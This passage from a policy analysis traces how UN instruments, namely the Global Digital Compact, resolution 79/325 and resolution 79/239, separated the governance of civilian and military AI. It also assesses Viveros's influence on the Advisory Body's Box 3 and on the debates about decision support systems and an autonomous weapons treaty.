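Box 3 is unsigned, and the report records only what most members could accept. It is unclear whether the box came out of the peace and security consultations. The members introduce Box 5, on children, and Box 6, on society, as summaries of points from their deep dives, but Box 3 has no such introduction.

The best evidence that Viveros helped write the box is that its opening closely resembles her post of 4 September 2024, which called AI "intrinsically dual-use and repurposable". The members had to submit the report by 31 August, and it includes a survey that ran until 21 August, so they were finishing the text at about the time she was preparing her post. She may have given the phrase to the Advisory Body or picked it up there. The co-lead title in her ICRAC profile makes it more plausible that she supplied the phrase, but a co-lead shares the work, so it could also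 have come from someone else.

Box 3 does not name decision support systems, the subject of Viveros's post. She would surely have named them if she had controlled the wording. Either she did not push for their inclusion or the other members did not accept it.

Other specialists held similar views. Gill and Zeng had also worked on arms control. Outside the Advisory Body, Stewart and Hinds (2023), two advisers at the Red Cross, wrote in *Algorithms of war* that decision support systems had received less attention, almost a year before Viveros made the same point. They also examined the claim that such systems would reduce harm to civilians. Wen Zhou and Anna Rosalie Greipl proposed limits on the design and use of these systems in the ICRC's *Artificial intelligence in military decision-making* (2024), which came out six days before Viveros's post. Viveros probably contributed to Box 3, given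 her expertise and the shared phrase, but any of several people could have supplied most of its content.

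## The Global Digital Compact and the separate track for military AI

UN member states adopted the *Global Digital Compact* on 22 September 2024, days after the Advisory Body published its final report. The Compact is an annex to the Pact for the Future, which heads of state and government agreed at that month's Summit of the Future. Member states promise in the Compact's fourth paragraph to pursue its objectives, principles, commitments and actions "in the non-military domain", but they don't define the phrase or give a reason for it.

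### How the phrase entered the text

The first revision, which the United Nations circulated in May 2024, has nearly the same fourth paragraph but no such limit. In *Second revision of the Global Digital Compact made available*, Digital Watch, a service that monitors digital policy, lists references to the non-military domain among the second revision's new elements.

That version, rev. 2 of 26 June, uses the phrase four times. Three of the uses concern cybersecurity: skills for public officials, standards for online commerce, and training in national digital programmes. The other, in paragraph 49, concerns efforts to advance "safe, secure, and trustworthy" AI. The clauses on a scientific panel and a global dialogue have no such limit. The drafters also added international humanitarian law to the foundations of digital cooperation in paragraph 5, which would have been odd in a purely civilian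 agreement.

Fifteen days later, the United Nations' *GDC Rev 3* (2024), dated 11 July, extended the limit to the whole Compact by moving the phrase to paragraph 4 and deleting the four narrower references. It also took humanitarian law out of paragraph 5 again and cut a remark in paragraph 32 that manipulated information can "amplify risks for international peace and security".

The ambassadors of Sweden and Zambia, who led the negotiations, put rev. 3 under a silence procedure, in which a text passes unless a state objects by a deadline. Several objected, including the European Union and the G77 group of developing countries, according to the blog post *Error 404-Global Digital Compact Not Found* (2024). The clause stayed in the text.

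Outside observers were unsure what the change meant. On a public mailing list in late August, Kiki Fong Lim welcomed the four references in rev. 2 but asked whether the new wording let governments set the Compact's principles aside in military matters. She also asked whether "military domain" included national security interests, or soldiers acting against civilians during unrest. Anna Karakhanyan repeated the questions after the 6 September version kept the same sentence, and the adopted text does not resolve them.

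The wording had a precedent. In the American-sponsored resolution of March 2024, the General Assembly defined safe, secure and trustworthy AI as AI in the non-military domain, and paragraph 49 of rev. 2 uses the same three adjectives. Diplomats may simply have extended a formula that had won consensus four months earlier, but this is an inference from the texts, since none of the drafts has an official explanation.

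The Advisory Body's members were still finishing their report in August. By then, rev. 3 of the Compact had been circulating for weeks, and the Compact's drafts already included a coordinating office built on Gill's. This may be why the members wrote in their summary that their proposed AI office should focus on civilian applications.

### What the Compact has in common with the final report

Two of the Advisory Body's seven recommendations became firm commitments in the Compact. The other five have looser counterparts.

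| Recommendation in the final report | Counterpart in the Compact |
|---|---|
| International scientific panel on AI | States commit to establish one within the UN |
| Policy dialogue, twice a year | States commit to start a Global Dialogue on AI Governance alongside existing UN meetings, with no set frequency |
| Exchange for AI standards | States call on standards organisations to collaborate |
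| Network to build capacity | States encourage partnerships and will use existing UN mechanisms |
| Global fund | The Secretary-General is to develop options for voluntary financing |
| Framework for training data | A new UN working group will discuss data governance in general |
| AI office in the Secretariat | The Secretary-General is to propose an office for digital coordination, built on Gill's |

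The Compact mentions the Advisory Body only once, in the passage on financing, and states weakened that passage during the summer. In rev. 2 they would have asked Guterres to establish a Global Fund for AI, but in the final version they asked him only for options that take the Advisory Body's idea into account.

The panel, the dialogue, the fund and the office were all in rev. 2, nearly three months before the final report came out. The diplomats and the experts worked in parallel, and Gill's office was close to both, so the overlap is weak evidence of who influenced whom.

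In the main text of the Pact, states decided to keep assessing the risks and possible opportunities of military AI. The Compact includes nothing from Box 3. States did not endorse the Advisory Body's call for a treaty on autonomous weapons by 2026. Stop Killer Robots, a coalition that campaigns for such a treaty, called the Pact's passage on these weapons "significantly weaker than earlier drafts" and blamed objections from a few states, including Russia, India, Britain and the United States.

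### What Viveros said in public

Viveros has mostly praised the final report's recommendations. Her November 2024 essay criticising civilian-only governance took its title from the report. In *Empowerment, Ownership, & Agency*, a podcast released on 17 June 2025 by the Carnegie Council, a New York ethics institute, she said that the seven recommendations "were adopted at the Summit of the Future". This is too generous, because the Compact contains little of the last five. But she added that states were still discussing the panel and the dialogue, and that there were "humongous problems and challenges in the implementation phase".

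The problems she named were gaps between rich and poor countries in infrastructure, computing power, data and skills. She did not mention the exclusion of military uses, although her host had just introduced her work on AI and war. On the same day, Global Partners Digital published its warning that a draft resolution would limit the panel and the dialogue to non-military uses.

She spoke about both bodies again in New York that November, at an event scheduled for the 19th and transcribed in the Carnegie Council's *Geopolitics in an Era of AGI* (2025). The moderator, Eleonore Fournier-Tombs of the UN University, asked whether the scientific panel was equipped to deal with ethics, alignment and international relations. Viveros called it "a very good foundation" and put weaponisation first in a list of everyday risks that she said nobody could ignore. She hoped the scientific panel's findings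 and the dialogue would lead to "some type of binding treaty". She again did not mention that neither body may deal with military AI, a limit the General Assembly had adopted nearly three months before the event.

Her remark to Rutkowska in 2025 that peace and security is "often wrongly excluded from global conversations" fits the Compact well, but she was answering a question about safe AI in general, and neither woman mentioned the Compact. Viveros appears to have said nothing in public, in English or Spanish, about the clause itself. She may have preferred not to criticise new institutions that she had helped to design.

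### The limit on the panel and the dialogue

The UN General Assembly set up both bodies on 26 August 2025 in resolution 79/325, which it adopted without a vote. The preamble to the Assembly's *Terms of reference and modalities for the establishment and functioning* (2025) confines the resolution and the activities of both bodies to the non-military domain, and adds that they "do not refer to artificial intelligence for military purposes".

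As with the Compact, the limit became stricter during drafting. Digital Watch's *Third revision of draft UNGA resolution for Scientific Panel on AI* describes the limit as an addition in rev. 3, of 24 June 2025, but Global Partners Digital had complained about it a week earlier, so rev. 2 presumably already contained some version of it. Under rev. 3, the resolution "focuses on" non-military AI and does not touch military development or use, but the panel and the dialogue had no such limit on their activities. A panel member could have argued that the limit applied only to the resolution and left the experts free to choose their subjects. In rev. 4, of 17 July, the drafters extended the limit to the activities of the panel and the dialogue, and the Assembly kept their wording.

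A preamble guides how a resolution is interpreted but does not usually impose duties, and the numbered paragraphs of resolution 79/325 contain no military exception. But the panel's 40 members are unlikely to take up military AI, because the Assembly appoints them, hears from their co-chairs up to twice a year and decides whether the panel continues.

The panel must produce an annual report that is "policy-relevant but non-prescriptive". The dialogue meets once a year for up to two days, though the Advisory Body had wanted it to meet twice a year. Its listed themes include human rights, human oversight and open-source models, but not peace and security. The Advisory Body had expected, according to a footnote in its final report, that the UN's disarmament office would contribute to the dialogue on military systems, but the resolution does not allow for this.

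The panel can still study some of what Viveros means by peace and security. At the New York event, she counted targeting in border control and predictive policing among her concerns, and police and border guards are not armed forces. The panel can also study the general-purpose models that armed forces buy, but not how those forces use them. This limit is awkward for a risk assessment. If a company sells the same model to hospitals and an air force, the panel may examine its error rate in diagnosis but not in the selection of targets.

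### Resolution 79/239 and the Geneva exchanges

The General Assembly created a separate track for military AI through its work on disarmament. On 24 December 2024 it passed resolution 79/239, *Artificial intelligence in the military domain and its implications*, by 159 votes to 2, with 5 abstentions, according to the UN General Assembly voting record. The resolution covers the military AI that the Compact leaves out, and it "does not cover artificial intelligence in the civilian domain".

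In the resolution, states affirm that international law, including humanitarian and human rights law, applies throughout the life of a military AI system. They list eleven stages, from "pre-design" to decommissioning, and the Compact has the same eleven in the same order. Viveros had asked for safeguards over a system's whole life, and both texts include that idea in principle. But neither has a rule for a system that passes from civilian to military hands partway through its life, the case that worries her most.

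The resolution is broader than the Geneva talks on autonomous weapons because it also covers "systems that support military operations", which include decision support systems. Three months after Viveros's post on targeting software, the Assembly asked Guterres to collect the views of states and others on military AI, with a focus on areas other than lethal autonomous weapons. The resolution does not mention the Advisory Body, but some of the dangers it lists, such as arms races and a lower threshold for conflict, are also in Box 3.

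Guterres delivered his report, *Artificial intelligence in the military domain and its implications* (A/80/78), in June 2025. It runs to 151 pages with its annexes and includes a catalogue of proposed norms, a survey of existing initiatives and his own conclusions. The summary of states' submissions is "without prejudice to their individual positions", so it does not commit any state to a position. According to the UN Office for Disarmament Affairs' web page *Artificial intelligence in the military domain*, the annex also contains the views of international and regional organisations.

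The report's discussion of targeting is similar to the example Viveros had worked through nine months earlier. UNRIC's *A debate moves from fiction to reality*, an explainer from a UN information centre, describes two of the report's concerns. Software that recommends strikes may lead people to defer too much to its output, and databases that link individuals to armed groups may misidentify them if the data are biased or incomplete. Viveros's post may have reached Guterres's staff, because ICRAC cited it in the submission it sent him in April 2025, presumably for this report. But the Red Cross had raised similar concerns about such software before she did, so the similarity is weak evidence of her influence.

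In late 2025 the Assembly took up the subject again in resolution 80/58. States agreed to hold informal exchanges on it the following year, as Bruun, Palayer and Boulanin write in *Artificial intelligence and international peace and security*. They met in Geneva from 15 to 17 June 2026. According to Arms Control Today's *UN Members Discuss AI in the Military Domain* (2026), government and academic experts briefed them on decision support systems and automatic targeting. One example was the Maven Smart System, which US forces had used to help identify targets in Iran between February and April. The United States, which operates the system, did not attend.

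### Viveros inside the military track

Much of the preparatory work on military AI takes place outside the UN, at the summits on Responsible AI in the Military Domain (REAIM) that began in The Hague in 2023. *Pathways to Action* (2026), the document from the summit in A Coruña, Spain, describes REAIM as a place to "incubate and nurture ideas" that complement parallel efforts, and takes note of both General Assembly resolutions. According to HCSS, Viveros has worked in this setting as a commissioner of the Global Commission on Responsible Artificial Intelligence in the Military Domain. She has thus argued against separating the governance of civilian and military AI while working in a specialised military forum.

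Using the forum that exists is not a contradiction. At the New York event in November 2025, Viveros also proposed getting around the separation with technical safeguards that stay with the technology "when it crosses domains". If a developer built a prohibition on lethal decisions into a model, it would matter less which UN body was responsible for the model.

This could work for a model that a company runs on its own servers, as long as the company does not relax the safeguard for a military customer. It works much less well for openly available models, since anyone with a copy can retrain it to remove the restrictions. Technical safeguards would therefore still need to be backed by legal rules, and she wants those rules to be global too.

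### The autonomous weapons treaty

Guterres, the Red Cross president and the Advisory Body all wanted a treaty on autonomous weapons by the end of 2026. States had not concluded one by July, when Viveros wrote that the Geneva talks had produced few results. The expert group in Geneva was only working out elements of an instrument, so even if it had fully agreed, states would still have had to negotiate a treaty. Less than a month of 2026 remains, so states will almost certainly miss the deadline.

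Part of the debate has moved to New York, where discussions on these weapons expanded during 2025, according to Bruun and colleagues. At the Carnegie Council, Viveros said that 2026 would be the Geneva group's final year and that the General Assembly was "what's next". She objected that only parties to the Geneva convention have a say in the group and that any of them can block a decision. In the Assembly, every UN member has a vote and a majority can adopt a text. But states that build the weapons can vote against a treaty and then stay out of it. Supporters would have to hope that the treaty still changed those states' conduct, which is far from certain.

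In the same discussion, Viveros said decision support systems were "the most dangerous systems", because armed forces already use them and people find it easy to hand decisions to them. A treaty limited to autonomous weapons would not cover those systems, even if states had finished it on time.

### Sidelined, or given a forum of its own?

According to Viveros's argument, the separation left the most dangerous uses of AI outside the UN's main institutions. The difference in resources supports her. Civilian AI has a standing panel of 40 experts, an annual report and a yearly dialogue with ministers. Military AI has had one report by the Secretary-General and three days of informal exchanges. In resolution 79/239, the Assembly encouraged UN bodies to share knowledge about military AI "through voluntary contributions". No UN scientific body is assigned to assess what military AI can do or how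 often it fails.

Defenders of the separation can point to decision support systems, which had no comparable UN forum in 2023. By June 2026 governments were discussing them by name in Geneva, with examples from a recent war. A sentence about military AI in the Compact would probably have achieved less, since the Compact is mostly about connectivity, data and development. The votes also suggest that military AI is harder to agree on. Resolution 79/325 passed without a vote, while two states voted against resolution 79/239. Two opponents cannot defeat a resolution in the Assembly, but they can hold up a text that states want to adopt by consensus.

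The clause in the Compact did not create either situation. Guterres had separated the two subjects in July 2023, when he announced the Advisory Body and a multilateral process on military AI in the same speech. States could have pursued resolution 79/239 without the Compact's limit and let the scientific panel study military AI without asking it to negotiate. The case for a separate negotiating forum is therefore much stronger than the case for restricting the panel. Evidence on how targeting software performs would be useful to the diplomats in Geneva, whichever body collected it.

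The General Assembly can reconsider the panel's terms of reference at its review of the Compact, during the session that opens in September 2027.
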